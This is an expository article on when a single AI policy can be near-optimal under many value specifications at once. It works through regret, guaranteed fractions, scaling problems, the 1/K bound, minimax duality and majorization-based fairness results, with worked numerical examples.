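# When one AI policy can be near-optimal under many value specifications at once

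## What does it mean for one policy to be near-optimal under many value specifications?

A policy is near-optimal under many value specifications when it achieves a large share of the best achievable value under every one of them. A policy is a rule, possibly randomised, that determines what a system does in each situation. A value specification is a function that scores outcomes or policies, and it represents one candidate for what the system should pursue. This matters for AI because developers seldom have a specification they can fully vouch for. They may have written down the wrong one, or the system's users may not agree on any. If a single policy comes close to the best result under all the candidates, picking the right one matters less.

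The question comes from combinatorial optimisation, the study of finding the best among a very large number of arrangements. Goel and Meyerson (2004), in *Simultaneous Optimization via Approximate Majorization for Concave Profits or Convex Costs*, studied tasks such as dividing network bandwidth among users and spreading jobs over machines. Some of these problems have a "poorly characterized" objective, because engineers and theorists had proposed many measures of a fair division that often conflicted. Goel and Meyerson therefore looked for one solution within a fixed factor of the optimum for every objective in a class, and worked out when such a solution exists. Researchers later applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy from numerical rewards. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, give each stakeholder a separate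 reward function and look for a few policies, at least one of which is close to optimal for each of many ways of combining the stakeholders' interests. They mention language models trained on feedback from people with different preferences as a recent case. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one policy against several possible reward functions, and proves that in a simple case the best policy spreads its choices evenly over the answers that are right under the different functions.

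### An everyday example

Suppose a user asks an AI model for an opinion on a short story, and the model can reply with either x, a full and blunt critique, or y, a few polite and general remarks. Specification A scores a reply by how much the story will improve, and specification B by how willing the writer will be to keep writing. The model's policy may be to always give x, to always give y, or to give x with some fixed probability and y otherwise. A fixed probability distribution over options, as in the last case, is called a lottery. The specification set is the collection of specifications under which the policy should do well, which here are A and B.

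Developers face this choice. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, leaves extremely blunt feedback off by default but lets users turn it on.

Real specification sets usually contain many more than two specifications. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) considers every reward function that fits what the designer knows so far, and this set can be infinite. The designer's knowledge may consist of upper and lower bounds from an expert, a user's answers to questions, or observations of the user's behavior.

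### Unknown values and contested values

A developer may need a specification set because one specification is right and the developer cannot tell which. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes the usual situation, in which the designer's true reward function is too complex to write down exactly and the system optimises a proxy, a specification that only approximates it. This problem is called misspecification. For a coding agent, the proxy might be the number of unit tests that the code passes. Asking the designer to be more exact has limited benefit because, as Regan and Boutilier note, people find it extremely difficult to put precise numbers on the strength of their preferences.

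The other reason is that people disagree about values, even when each knows exactly what they want. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of a series of sensitive prompts. A model then ranked the same replies using OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Their disagreements with the model clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI concluded that, because of some disagreements among participants, no single default will satisfy everyone. How close one could come remains an open question.

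The same mathematics covers both moral disagreement between people and one person's moral uncertainty. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) give each moral theory a weight, which can stand for either the share of people who endorse the theory or one person's confidence in it. Disagreement can also lead to uncertainty. According to *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), uncertainty about norms is the rational response to seeing that people and theories disagree. Developers often mention the two together. For example, Anthropic asks for good judgment "in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement" in *Claude's new constitution*.

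The same result means different things when values are unknown and when they are contested. If they are unknown, only the shortfall under the true specification is a real loss, and asking further questions can shrink the set of possible specifications. If they are contested, each specification reflects what somebody values, so a shortfall under any of them is a loss for someone, and learning more about the people concerned may not shrink the set.

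### Three ways to measure closeness

Here, v(π) is the value policy π obtains under specification v, and best(v) is the highest value any policy could obtain under v.

- **Regret** is best(v) − v(π), the value that the policy leaves on the table under v.
- The **guaranteed fraction** is the smallest value of v(π) / best(v) over the specification set, and lies between 0 and 1.
- The **approximation factor** is 1 divided by the guaranteed fraction, and so at least 1. Where the numbers are costs, it is the worst ratio of the policy's cost to the lowest possible cost.

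A simultaneous approximation is one solution that meets a given approximation factor for every objective in a class. *Compatibility of Max and Sum Objectives for Committee Selection and k-Facility Location* (2025) makes explicit that the solution is compared with each objective's own optimum. An approximation factor of 1.25 is equivalent to a guaranteed fraction of 0.8. Goel and Meyerson state results as factors above 1, while Kim and colleagues use fractions below 1.

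Donor heart allocation in the United States gives an example of such fractions. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked stakeholders what outcomes they wanted and built a single utility function from the answers. Measured by that function, the current rules achieve 0.66 of what a planner with perfect hindsight could have achieved, and an optimised policy achieves 0.95. Both fractions are for one specification, whereas a guaranteed fraction is the lowest such fraction across a whole set of specifications.

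Suppose the blunt critique x is worth 10 under A and 1 under B, and the polite remarks y are worth 2 under both. If the model gives x with probability p and y otherwise, the expected value is 2 + 8p under A and 2 − p under B.

Under the maximin criterion from decision theory, the best policy is the one with the highest worst-case value. The worst case here is the value under B, which is never above the value under A. It falls as p rises, so the best choice is p = 0, which means the model always gives y and guarantees a value of at least 2.

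One may instead want to minimize the worst-case regret. The regret is 8(1 − p) under A and p under B. The first falls with p and the second rises, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at p = 8/9 and gives a worst-case regret of 8/9.

The guaranteed fraction is highest when the fraction under A, (2 + 8p)/10, equals the fraction under B, (2 − p)/2. This happens at p = 8/13, where both are 9/13, or about 0.69.

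| Policy | Value under A | Value under B | Worst-case regret | Guaranteed fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y alone | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.20 |
| x with probability 8/13 | 6.92 | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.69 |
| x with probability 8/9 | 9.11 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| x alone | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Maximin seems overly cautious here, because it gives up 8 points under A to gain one point under B. Regan and Boutilier object that maximin guards against the worst specification even where no policy could do much better, whereas regret penalises a policy only if another policy would have done better under the same specification. No policy can score above 2 under B, so low scores there are partly unavoidable. Regret and the guaranteed fraction both allow for that, but a point lost under B counts as one point when measured by regret and as half of the achievable score when measured by the fraction.

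In *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2000) compare maximin, minimax regret and the competitive ratio (another name for the approximation factor). Their model concerns uncertainty about the state of the world, but one can replace states with specifications. They prove that any pattern of choices that fits one criterion also fits the other two, given a suitable change in the numbers. The criteria give different results in the table only because the numbers were fixed in advance, so a good deal depends on what those numbers mean.

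### The scaling problem

Suppose that somebody adds 10 to every score under B, so that x is worth 11 and y is worth 12. Nobody's preferences have changed. Or suppose that somebody multiplies every score under B by 10. Again the preferences are the same, and only the unit differs. The recommended probability of giving x nevertheless moves:

| Change to B | Best worst-case value | Lowest worst-case regret | Highest guaranteed fraction |
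|---|---|---|---|
| None | p = 0 | p = 8/9 | p = 8/13, fraction 0.69 |
| Add 10 | p = 1 | p = 8/9 | p = 48/53, fraction 0.92 |
| Multiply by 10 | p = 1 | p = 4/9 | p = 8/13, fraction 0.69 |

Adding a constant to a specification's values changes the ratio but not the regret, while changing the unit changes the regret but not the ratio. Either change can affect which policy has the best worst-case value. In this example, that policy ranges from never giving the blunt critique to always giving it. A guaranteed fraction is therefore meaningful only with a stated zero point, and regrets can be compared across specifications only in a common unit.

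Many of the value specifications used for language models have no fixed zero point. Developers commonly fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of replies with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers one reply to the other. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, only the difference affects this probability, so adding the same constant to every reward fits the data equally well. "Ninety per cent of the best reward" therefore has no meaning for such a model until someone chooses where zero is.

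In some settings the zero point is obvious. Goel and Meyerson, for example, study how to divide up resources, and they require every objective to be 0 when nobody receives anything. In other settings, one has to choose it. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how economists often assign zero to doing nothing, to the status quo or to an outside option. When Marklund and colleagues discuss a coding agent for a power grid, they use a similar baseline, the value of the grid as people run it today, which the operator keeps if the agent does nothing. With a status-quo zero, however, a policy that makes matters worse has a negative fraction, and if no policy can improve on the status quo under some specification, the ratio for that specification requires dividing by zero.

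The older puzzle is how to compare units. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* starts from the observation that the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, and that comparing moral theories raises a formally analogous problem. A practical version arises in machine learning. The reward systems in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) have different native scales, and its comparison relies on rewards normalised within each system.

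A simple remedy is the zero-one rule, which gives the worst available option 0 and the best available option 1 under every specification. After any rescaling with a best value of 1, regret is 1 minus the fraction of the best value achieved, so all three criteria recommend the same policy. In the example, the rule makes x worth 1 under A and 0 under B, and y the opposite, so the model should choose each with probability 1/2. But the answer depends on which other options are available. Suppose we add a third reply that is worth 0 under both specifications on the original scale, which nobody would choose. The rule now gives x scores of 1 and 0.5, and y scores of 0.2 and 1, and the recommended probability of choosing x moves from 1/2 back to 8/13.

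*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* raises a related objection. Any statistical rule that rescales separately for each decision can rank one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. The article tentatively favours equalising the variance of each theory's scores over the whole range of decisions an agent might face. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* tests five methods against four axioms and finds that only the zero-one rule satisfies all four. Equal variance sets a common unit but no zero point, so it can support comparisons of regret but cannot by itself support a guaranteed fraction.

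*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about this approach. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to argue that plural values have no common measure, and hence no correct weights. A guaranteed fraction avoids part of this problem because it compares each policy only with the best policy under the same specification, so nobody has to decide how many units of A are worth one unit of B. But it still treats 69% of the best under A as on a par with 69% of the best under B, and it assumes that each value on its own has a meaningful zero and scale. Someone who fully accepts Berlin's view has reason to reject both assumptions.

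### A stronger demand than Pareto optimality or a good average

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better under one specification without doing worse under another. This is a weak requirement. In the example, raising p always helps under A and hurts under B, so every lottery between x and y is Pareto-optimal, including y alone, which has a guaranteed fraction of only 0.20. A policy with a high guaranteed fraction may not be Pareto-optimal, but this is harmless because any policy that beats it under one specification and matches it under the rest has a guaranteed fraction at least as high. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) finds the same gap between Pareto-optimality and near-optimality in a problem about groups of people who try to reach targets. Some Pareto-optimal solution is near-optimal for every group,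 to a degree that depends on the number of groups, but the solution that does most for the worst-off group can be arbitrarily far from optimal for some group, even when there are only two.

A policy that maximises the average value over specifications can still be far from optimal under some of them. For example, with 100 equally weighted specifications, option u might be worth 1 under 99 of them and 0 under the last, while option v is worth 0.9 under all of them. Option u has the higher average, 0.99 against 0.9, although it obtains nothing under the last specification and v is never more than a tenth below the best. However, a policy that is near-optimal under every specification is also near-optimal on average. If values are non-negative and a policy obtains at least a fraction f of the best value under each specification, then its weighted average is at least f times the weighted average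 of those best values, whatever the weights. No policy's average can exceed the average of the best values, so the policy also obtains at least a fraction f of the best possible average.

A drawback of the three worst-case criteria is that they ignore how many people hold each view. Brafman and Tennenholtz note that duplicating a state of the world doesn't change the choice under any of them, and the same holds for duplicating a specification. Ninety-nine people who share a view therefore have no more influence than one person who dissents. Many will find that objectionable when values are contested, and when values are unknown, a developer with trustworthy probabilities has good reason to use them.

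Requiring one policy to be good under every specification is also more demanding than requiring a good policy for each. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an algorithm that learns a separate near-optimal policy for each of M reward functions, with extra exploration that grows only with the logarithm of M. This helps when someone can tell which reward function applies at the time the system has to act.

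## How much can one policy always guarantee, and when is no more possible?

For any K value specifications that never give a negative score, some policy obtains at least 1/K of the best achievable value under each of them. With two specifications, for example, it obtains at least half. Kawase and Sumita (2018) prove the 1/K guarantee in *Randomized Strategies for Robust Combinatorial Optimization* using a policy that picks one of the K specifications uniformly at random and follows the best policy for that specification throughout.

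For any specification v, the system has a 1/K chance of following the policy that is best under v and obtaining best(v). Otherwise, it follows a policy chosen for another specification and obtains at least zero under v. Its expected value under v is therefore at least best(v)/K.

In the short-story example, a coin flip between the blunt critique and the polite remarks is worth 6 out of 10 under A and 1.5 out of 2 under B. It therefore guarantees 0.6 of the maximum under either specification, more than the proven 0.5 but less than the best lottery's 0.69. The proof requires that no score be negative. If each of two policies is worth 1 under its own specification and −5 under the other, a coin flip is worth −2 under both, and no other lottery has a better worst case.

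The guarantee covers expected value before a policy is drawn at random. The policy that is drawn may have no value under some specifications. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Mastin, Jaillet and Chin, 2014) assumes an adversary who picks the worst scenario knowing the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. This assumption fits a developer who is unsure which specification is right, since the right one doesn't change in response to the draw. It also fits language models fairly well, because they already sample their replies. For instance, in *Safety Game* (2025), a model commits to one lottery over candidate replies without observing which of two intents the user has.

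### Why no general guarantee can be higher

Suppose there are K options, and option i is worth 1 under specification i and 0 under all the others. A lottery that picks option i with probability pᵢ has an expected value of pᵢ under specification i. Since the K probabilities add up to 1, at least one of them is 1/K or less. No lottery can guarantee more than 1/K in this example, so no higher guarantee can hold for all sets of K specifications. A deterministic policy picks one option and gets 0 under every other specification, so it guarantees 0 whenever K is 2 or more.

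The benefit of randomising looks smaller in this example when measured by regret. Every deterministic choice has a worst-case regret of 1, and the best lottery has 1 − 1/K, so with 100 specifications the regret falls only from 1 to 0.99. Mastin and colleagues prove that a lottery can never cut the worst-case regret by more than a factor of K. Their proof considers the option with the lowest average regret across the K specifications. Because regrets are never negative, this option's worst regret is at most K times its average. No lottery can have a worst-case regret below that average.

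They also give an example in which a lottery reduces worst-case regret by the full factor of K. The task is to choose one of K items, each of which causes a loss of 1 in its own scenario and no loss in the others. Any fixed choice has a worst-case regret of 1, while choosing uniformly at random lowers the worst-case expected regret to 1/K. Lotteries thus reduce regret most when each option fails under only a few specifications, and very little when each option succeeds under only a few.

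### How a compromise option raises the guarantee

Real options usually have some value under more than one specification. The table starts with two options that each have value under only one specification, then adds a third option in three ways. Each pair of numbers gives an option's value under A, then under B.

| Options | Best lottery | Guaranteed fraction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Each with probability 1/2 | 0.50 |
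| The same plus (0.8, 0.8) | The new option alone | 0.80 |
| The same plus (0.4, 0.4) | Each original option with probability 1/2 | 0.50 |
| The same plus (0.9, 0.3) | The new option with probability 5/8, (0, 1) with probability 3/8 | 0.56 |

Each option can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its values under the two specifications. A lottery's values are a weighted average of the options' values, so the possible lotteries fill the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. With only the two original options, the hull is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and a coin flip between them gives the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). Adding an option at (0.8, 0.8) extends the hull beyond this line, while an option at (0.4, 0.4) falls short of the line and is worse than the coin flip under both specifications.

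The last row is less obvious, because (0.9, 0.3) on its own guarantees only 0.3, less than the 0.4 that (0.4, 0.4) guarantees. But (0.9, 0.3) lies beyond the line, and mixing it with (0, 1) makes up for its low value under B. So whether an option is worth having depends on whether it extends the hull towards points where value is high under every specification, not on the option's own worst case.

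The even draw between separate optima, which proves the 1/K bound, can miss a good compromise. In the second row of the table, (0.8, 0.8) is not the best option under either specification, so the draw never selects it. If the compromise were worth 0.99 under both, a developer who trained one model per specification and chose between them at random would still miss it, and would give up nearly half the available value.

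Sometimes a policy can compromise by dividing a resource. In *Fair welfare maximization*, Goel, Meyerson and Weber (2008) consider two people who share one unit of food, where the first person gets twice as much utility from any given amount. An egalitarian specification counts only the utility of the worse-off person, and a utilitarian one adds the two utilities. The egalitarian optimum gives the first person 20% of the food, and the utilitarian optimum gives 80%. Giving the first person 36% achieves about 89% of the best possible score under both specifications, whereas the best lottery between the two optima guarantees about 86%. Goel and colleagues note that a bound of one over the number of people is easy to obtain, and they improve it to a logarithmic bound for a restricted class of specifications.

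The same issue arises in training language models. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) notes that in general no single policy maximises several rewards at once. Developers usually train on a weighted sum of the rewards, which, the paper argues, makes the rewards compete in every update and leaves each under-optimised. Its method, PRISM, trains a separate policy for each reward and another for replies to avoid, then combines them through their logits, the raw scores a model assigns to possible next words.

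This kind of mixing differs from a lottery, despite the title, because adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, which favours replies that are fairly likely under every policy. Suppose one policy gives reply x with probability 60%, a compromise with 39% and reply y with 1%, while another gives x with 1%, the compromise with 39% and y with 60%. An even lottery between the policies gives the compromise 39% of the time, while multiplying their probabilities with equal weights gives it about 72% of the time. On science questions, PRISM's overall score beat the strongest rival method's by 17.8, 8.0 and 0.6 points on three small models. These scores are averages, so they don't measure how close each reward came to its own optimum.

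### The minimax identity

To prove that a guarantee is achievable, one only has to produce a policy that achieves it. To prove that nothing better exists, it might seem necessary to check every lottery. John von Neumann's minimax theorem offers a shortcut. First divide each specification by its best value, so that uₖ(π) = vₖ(π) / best(vₖ) is the fraction that policy π obtains under specification k. When options and specifications are finite in number,

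max over lotteries π of [ min over k of uₖ(π) ] = min over weights q of [ max over policies π of Σ qₖuₖ(π) ].

The left side is the best guaranteed fraction. For each set of non-negative weights on the specifications that add up to 1, there is a highest weighted average that any policy obtains. The right side is the lowest of these highest averages.

One half of the identity is easy to prove. A policy's lowest score is at most any weighted average of its scores, and that average is at most the highest average any policy achieves with the same weights. For every weighting, this highest average is therefore an upper bound on the guaranteed fraction.

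The other half shows that some weighting gives a ceiling equal to the best guarantee. Suppose no lottery obtains at least t under every specification. Then the convex hull of achievable values does not intersect the region where every coordinate is at least t. Both sets are convex, so a flat surface separates them. The direction perpendicular to this surface, pointing towards the region, has no negative entries, because the region extends upwards without limit in every coordinate. Rescaled to add up to 1, these entries form a weighting under which every policy averages less than t.

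To prove that no policy can guarantee more than a given score, it is enough to find one weighting of the value specifications under which no policy averages more than that score. Only deterministic policies need checking, because a lottery over policies never averages more than the best policy in it. Computer scientists call this Yao's principle, after Andrew Yao, who proposed it in 1977 for proving limits on randomised algorithms. To show that every randomised algorithm does badly on some input, one finds a probability distribution over inputs on which every deterministic algorithm does badly on average.

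For the K options with nothing in common, equal weights give every option an average of 1/K, so no policy can guarantee more than 1/K. With the compromise option (0.8, 0.8), equal weights give averages of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so no policy can guarantee more than 0.8. In the short-story example, the blunt critique obtains fractions of 1 on A and 0.5 on B, and the polite remarks obtain 0.2 and 1. Equal weights give averages of 0.75 and 0.6, so 0.75 is a valid ceiling, but not the lowest one. With a weight of 5/13 on A and 8/13 on B, both replies average 9/13, or about 0.69. The best lottery achieves exactly this value, so no policy can beat it.

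The worst weighting does not represent how important or likely each specification is. It is also unsafe to train a system on that weighting and use whatever policy comes out. With K options that have nothing in common, all the options tie for the best weighted average, but each one alone guarantees 0. The best guarantee comes from mixing them in the right proportions, but that mixture has the same weighted average as each option alone, so training on the average does not favor it.

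### Finding the best lottery with a linear program

We can find the best lottery by solving a linear program, which maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints. Computers can solve very large linear programs. The variables here are the probability of each option and a number t. The program maximises t, requiring that the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1, and that the lottery's expected value is at least t under each rescaled specification.

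Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. Here the dual finds the worst weighting of the specifications, the one that minimises the highest weighted average any option achieves. Solving both programs gives the best lottery and a proof that no other lottery beats it. Mastin and colleagues derive the same pairing for regret, with the adversary's problem as the dual. Kawase and Sumita add that some best lottery uses at most K options, where K is the number of specifications, so with three specifications it needs at most three options, even if a million are available.

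There are often too many options to list. Choosing whether to include each of thirty items, for example, gives more than a billion possible combinations. If each specification adds up scores for the chosen items, the program can use one variable per item, the probability of including it. These probabilities can then be converted into a lottery over combinations. Kawase and Sumita show that this is efficient for several standard kinds of constraint, such as a limit on the number of items.

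Another approach, the multiplicative weights method, requires only a way to find a good policy for one weighted total at a time. It starts with equal weights, finds a policy for them, raises the weights of the specifications under which that policy did badly, and repeats. The result is a lottery that gives each round's policy equal probability. With the options (1, 0) and (0, 1), choosing the first raises the weight on B, so the second soon becomes the better choice, and over many rounds each is chosen about half the time. If the policy found in each round reaches only a fraction α of the best weighted total, the lottery still achieves about α times the best possible guarantee.

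Finding the best guarantee is harder when the policy must be deterministic. Suppose a policy chooses a set of at most r items, and each specification counts how many of them belong to a particular group. Kawase and Sumita show that it is NP-hard to decide whether any such set includes an item from every group. The best deterministic guarantee is above zero exactly when such a set exists, so no efficient algorithm can even tell whether it is above zero unless P equals NP. An efficient algorithm can, however, find the best lottery over sets for the same problem.

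### What happens when every specification is allowed

The 1/K bound becomes useless as K grows without limit, but a useful guarantee can still exist for an infinite set of specifications. For example, any guarantee that holds under two specifications also holds under all of their infinitely many weighted averages. How strong a guarantee is possible depends on how much the specifications differ.

Suppose the set contains every non-negative function on N options. Choosing an option uniformly at random picks the best one with probability 1/N whatever the function, so the guaranteed fraction is at least 1/N. No policy can guarantee more, because every policy chooses some option with probability at most 1/N, and the set includes a function that values that option at 1 and everything else at 0. The guarantee therefore goes to zero as N grows. An AI system that makes 20 two-way choices in a row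 has over a million possible courses of action, so the guarantee can shrink exponentially with the length of the task. Any useful guarantee for such a system requires restricting the specification set.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers a system that observes an expert in one environment and must then act in another. In the paper's example, if every reward function that fits the expert's behaviour is allowed, with no limit on the size of the rewards, the worst-case regret is infinite for every policy. Minimizing worst-case regret then gives no basis for choosing between policies.

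Bounding the rewards makes the regret finite but not necessarily small. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that if every reward lies between b and c, every policy, even the worst, comes within c − b of optimal per step. A guarantee is therefore useful only if it is tighter than c − b.

### A specification and its negation

If a set contains both a specification and its negation, that severely limits what any policy can guarantee across the set. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves this for a reward R between 0 and 1 and its opposite, 1 − R. Over t steps, any policy's total rewards under R and 1 − R add up to t. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals possible under R. A policy that obtains a total of G under R has regret M − G under R and G − m under 1 − R. These regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M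 − m)/2 or more.

The best anyone can do is aim for the midpoint, for example by flipping a coin to choose between the best and the worst policy for R. If the values run from 0 to 1, this guarantees a fraction of 1/2. If zero instead stands for the status quo and the mirror is −R, any gain under one specification is a loss under the other. No policy can then guarantee a positive fraction, and a policy that leaves everything as it is guarantees 0.

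The mirror image matters because evidence may not rule it out. The paper considers a system whose reward signal may be corrupt. If a robot receives a high reward for standing in the shower, that reward may be false, but if it bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes may be the false one. If any corruption is possible, the robot can't tell from observation which rewards are true. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) applies the result to learning from people. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable account of how the person turns goals into actions, so behaviour alone can't rule out the mirror image either.

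Milder conflict is almost universal and much less harmful. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. They prove that, when all randomised policies are available, every pair is hackable unless both functions rank the policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. But a hackable pair may still have a guaranteed fraction of 1, because one policy can be optimal under both. In their example of a cleaning robot, one function rewards cleaning any of three rooms and the other rewards cleaning only the attic. Cleaning just the attic is worse than cleaning just the other two rooms under the first function and better under the second, but cleaning all three is optimal under both.

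Excluding each objective's negation is not always enough to keep regret low. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* also considers environments in which only a few states can have a false reward and the system can move around freely. An agent that maximises either the observed reward or its best estimate of the true reward can still suffer an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. Goel and Meyerson instead require that no objective falls when somebody receives more, which rules out the negation of every non-constant objective.

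## When is one solution nearly best for an infinite class of objectives?

One solution can be nearly best for infinitely many objectives if every objective counts all people equally and none scores an unequal division above an equal division of the same total. Examples include the total of everyone's shares, the smallest share, and the sum of the shares' square roots. Goel and Meyerson prove that if an allocation is within a given factor of the optimum on n tests, where n is the number of people, it is within that factor for every such objective. They also prove that when the resource is freely divisible, some allocation achieves this with a factor that grows only logarithmically in a measure of imbalance.

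### Majorization

Majorization ranks lists of numbers by how evenly they spread the same total. Suppose three people share 12 units, divided either as (3, 4, 5) or as (1, 4, 7). The poorest person gets 3 units in the first division and 1 in the second, and the two poorest together get 7 in the first and 5 in the second. Because (3, 4, 5) gives at least as much in every such comparison, (1, 4, 7) majorizes (3, 4, 5).

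Let Pₖ(x) be the sum of the k smallest entries of x. Then y majorizes x if their totals are equal and Pₖ(x) ≥ Pₖ(y) for every k. Some pairs can't be ranked this way. For example, neither (3, 3, 6) nor (2, 5, 5) majorizes the other, because the poorest person gets more under the first division (3 versus 2), but the two poorest together get more under the second (7 versus 6).

Economists used the same comparison earlier to measure inequality. According to Goel and colleagues, Lorenz proposed in 1905 to plot how much the poorest part of a population owns, and Dalton showed in 1920 that a suitable transfer from a richer to a poorer person reduces inequality. Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya introduced the term "majorization" in 1934, according to *Contributions of Issai Schur to Analysis* (2007).

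Transfers also explain why majorization matters for objectives. If y majorizes x, a finite number of transfers from richer to poorer people turns y into x. *Diversity as Majorization* (2026) calls these Robin Hood transfers. For example, moving 2 units from the richest person to the poorest turns (1, 4, 7) into (3, 4, 5).

By the Hardy–Littlewood–Pólya theorem, y majorizes x exactly when U(x) ≥ U(y) for every symmetric concave function U. A function is symmetric if swapping any two people's shares leaves the score unchanged. It is concave if a weighted average of two allocations scores at least as high as the same weighted average of their scores, which is a form of diminishing returns.

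A transfer that turns (1, 4, 7) into (3, 4, 5) cannot lower the score, because (3, 4, 5) is two thirds of (1, 4, 7) plus one third of (7, 4, 1). Those two lists have the same score by symmetry, so their mixture scores at least as high by concavity. Conversely, suppose one list scores at least as high as another under every symmetric concave function. Each Pₖ is such a function, because it is the lowest total held by any group of k people, so the first list has every Pₖ at least as high. The total and its negative are also symmetric and concave, so the two lists must have the same total. *A New Look at the Hardy-Littlewood-Pólya Inequality of Majorization* (2021) gives the version for costs, in which convex functions replace concave ones and the inequality reverses.

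### From infinitely many objectives to n tests

The theorem only compares divisions of the same total. In most problems the total varies between allocations, and often no feasible allocation is at least as even as all the others. Goel and Meyerson therefore consider objectives that are symmetric and concave, never fall when somebody receives more, and equal 0 when nobody receives anything. Besides the examples above, the class includes the geometric mean of the shares and the sum of log(1 + xᵢ).

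Let best(Pₖ) be the highest value of Pₖ that any feasible allocation achieves. An allocation x is within a factor α of the optimum for every objective in the class exactly when Pₖ(x) ≥ best(Pₖ)/α for each k from 1 to n.

The tests are necessary because each Pₖ belongs to the class. To show they are also sufficient, suppose x passes them all, and let y be any other feasible allocation and U any objective in the class.

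1. Multiply every share in x by α. The result, αx, may not be feasible, but Pₖ(αx) ≥ Pₖ(y) for every k.
2. Lower the largest shares of αx to a common ceiling until the total equals that of y, and call the result z. The sums that include only shares below the ceiling have not changed. From there on, Pₖ(z) rises with k in equal steps, while Pₖ(y) rises in steps that never shrink. The two meet at k = n, so Pₖ(y) cannot be above Pₖ(z) on the way.
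3. So y majorizes z, and by the Hardy–Littlewood–Pólya theorem U(z) ≥ U(y). No share in z is larger than in αx, so U(αx) ≥ U(z).
4. The allocation x is a mixture of αx, with weight 1/α, and the allocation in which everyone has nothing. Since U is concave and U(0) = 0, U(x) ≥ U(αx)/α. Putting the steps together, U(x) ≥ U(y)/α.

*Fair Price Discrimination* (2023) gives a version of this proof that uses one test for every fraction of a population, from the very poorest to everyone.

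Goel and Meyerson give an example in which no allocation is best for every objective. Three people's shares must add up to 6, and 2x₁ + x₂ can be at most 3, so each unit given to the first person uses twice as much of that limit as a unit given to the second.

| Allocation | Smallest share | Two smallest | Total | Guaranteed fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 4) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.67 |
| (0, 3, 3) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
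| (0.75, 1.5, 3.75) | 0.75 | 2.25 | 6 | 0.75 |

The best possible smallest share is 1 and the best possible sum of the two smallest is 3, but no allocation achieves both. If the smallest share is m, then x₁ is at least m, so the first two shares add up to at most 3 − m. The corresponding fractions of the best possible values, m and (3 − m)/3, are equal at m = 0.75, which gives the last row. This compromise does much better than 75% for most objectives. For example, it obtains over 99.9% of the best score under the sum of square roots.

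The requirement that U(0) = 0 is another case of the zero-point problem. The sum of the logarithms of the shares, a common objective in network design, does not meet it. *Pricing for Fairness* (Cho and Goel, 2005) states that U(x) ≥ U(y/α) still holds without this requirement, so x is at least as good as any rival allocation y after all of y's shares are divided by α. This guarantee is about resources and does not imply that x achieves any particular fraction of the best score.

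The tests also make the best compromise easy to compute when the constraints are linear. The sum of the k smallest shares equals the maximum over c of Σᵢ min(xᵢ, c) − (n − k)c, which a linear program can maximise. Goel and Meyerson solve one program for each best(Pₖ) and one more for the allocation with the highest guaranteed fraction.

### Why a good compromise exists

The existence proof assumes that the feasible set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two feasible allocations is also feasible. This holds for a divisible resource with linear constraints, and also for an AI system that can randomise, if each person's share is their expected utility. Equality then means equal expected utility, so a policy that gives everything to one person drawn at random counts as perfectly equal.

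When several allocations are averaged, the sum of the k smallest shares in the result is at least the average of the same sums for the original allocations. So, much as in the proof of the 1/K bound, averaging the n allocations that are best for the n tests gives an allocation that is within a factor of n of the best on every test.

Goel and Meyerson improve on this by averaging only a few of the n allocations. Let aₖ = best(Pₖ)/k, the highest average share that the k poorest people can have. This number never falls as k rises, because in the allocation that is best for the k poorest, adding the next-poorest person cannot lower the average.

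We start the collection with the allocation that is best for k = 1. We then go through k = 2, 3 and so on, and add the allocation that is best for k only when aₖ is more than twice its value at the last addition. If we skip k, and i is the last value before it for which we added an allocation, then the k poorest people in that allocation average at least aᵢ, which is at least half of aₖ. So for every test, some allocation in the collection reaches at least half of the optimum. If the collection has m members, their average reaches at least 1/(2m) of the optimum on every test.

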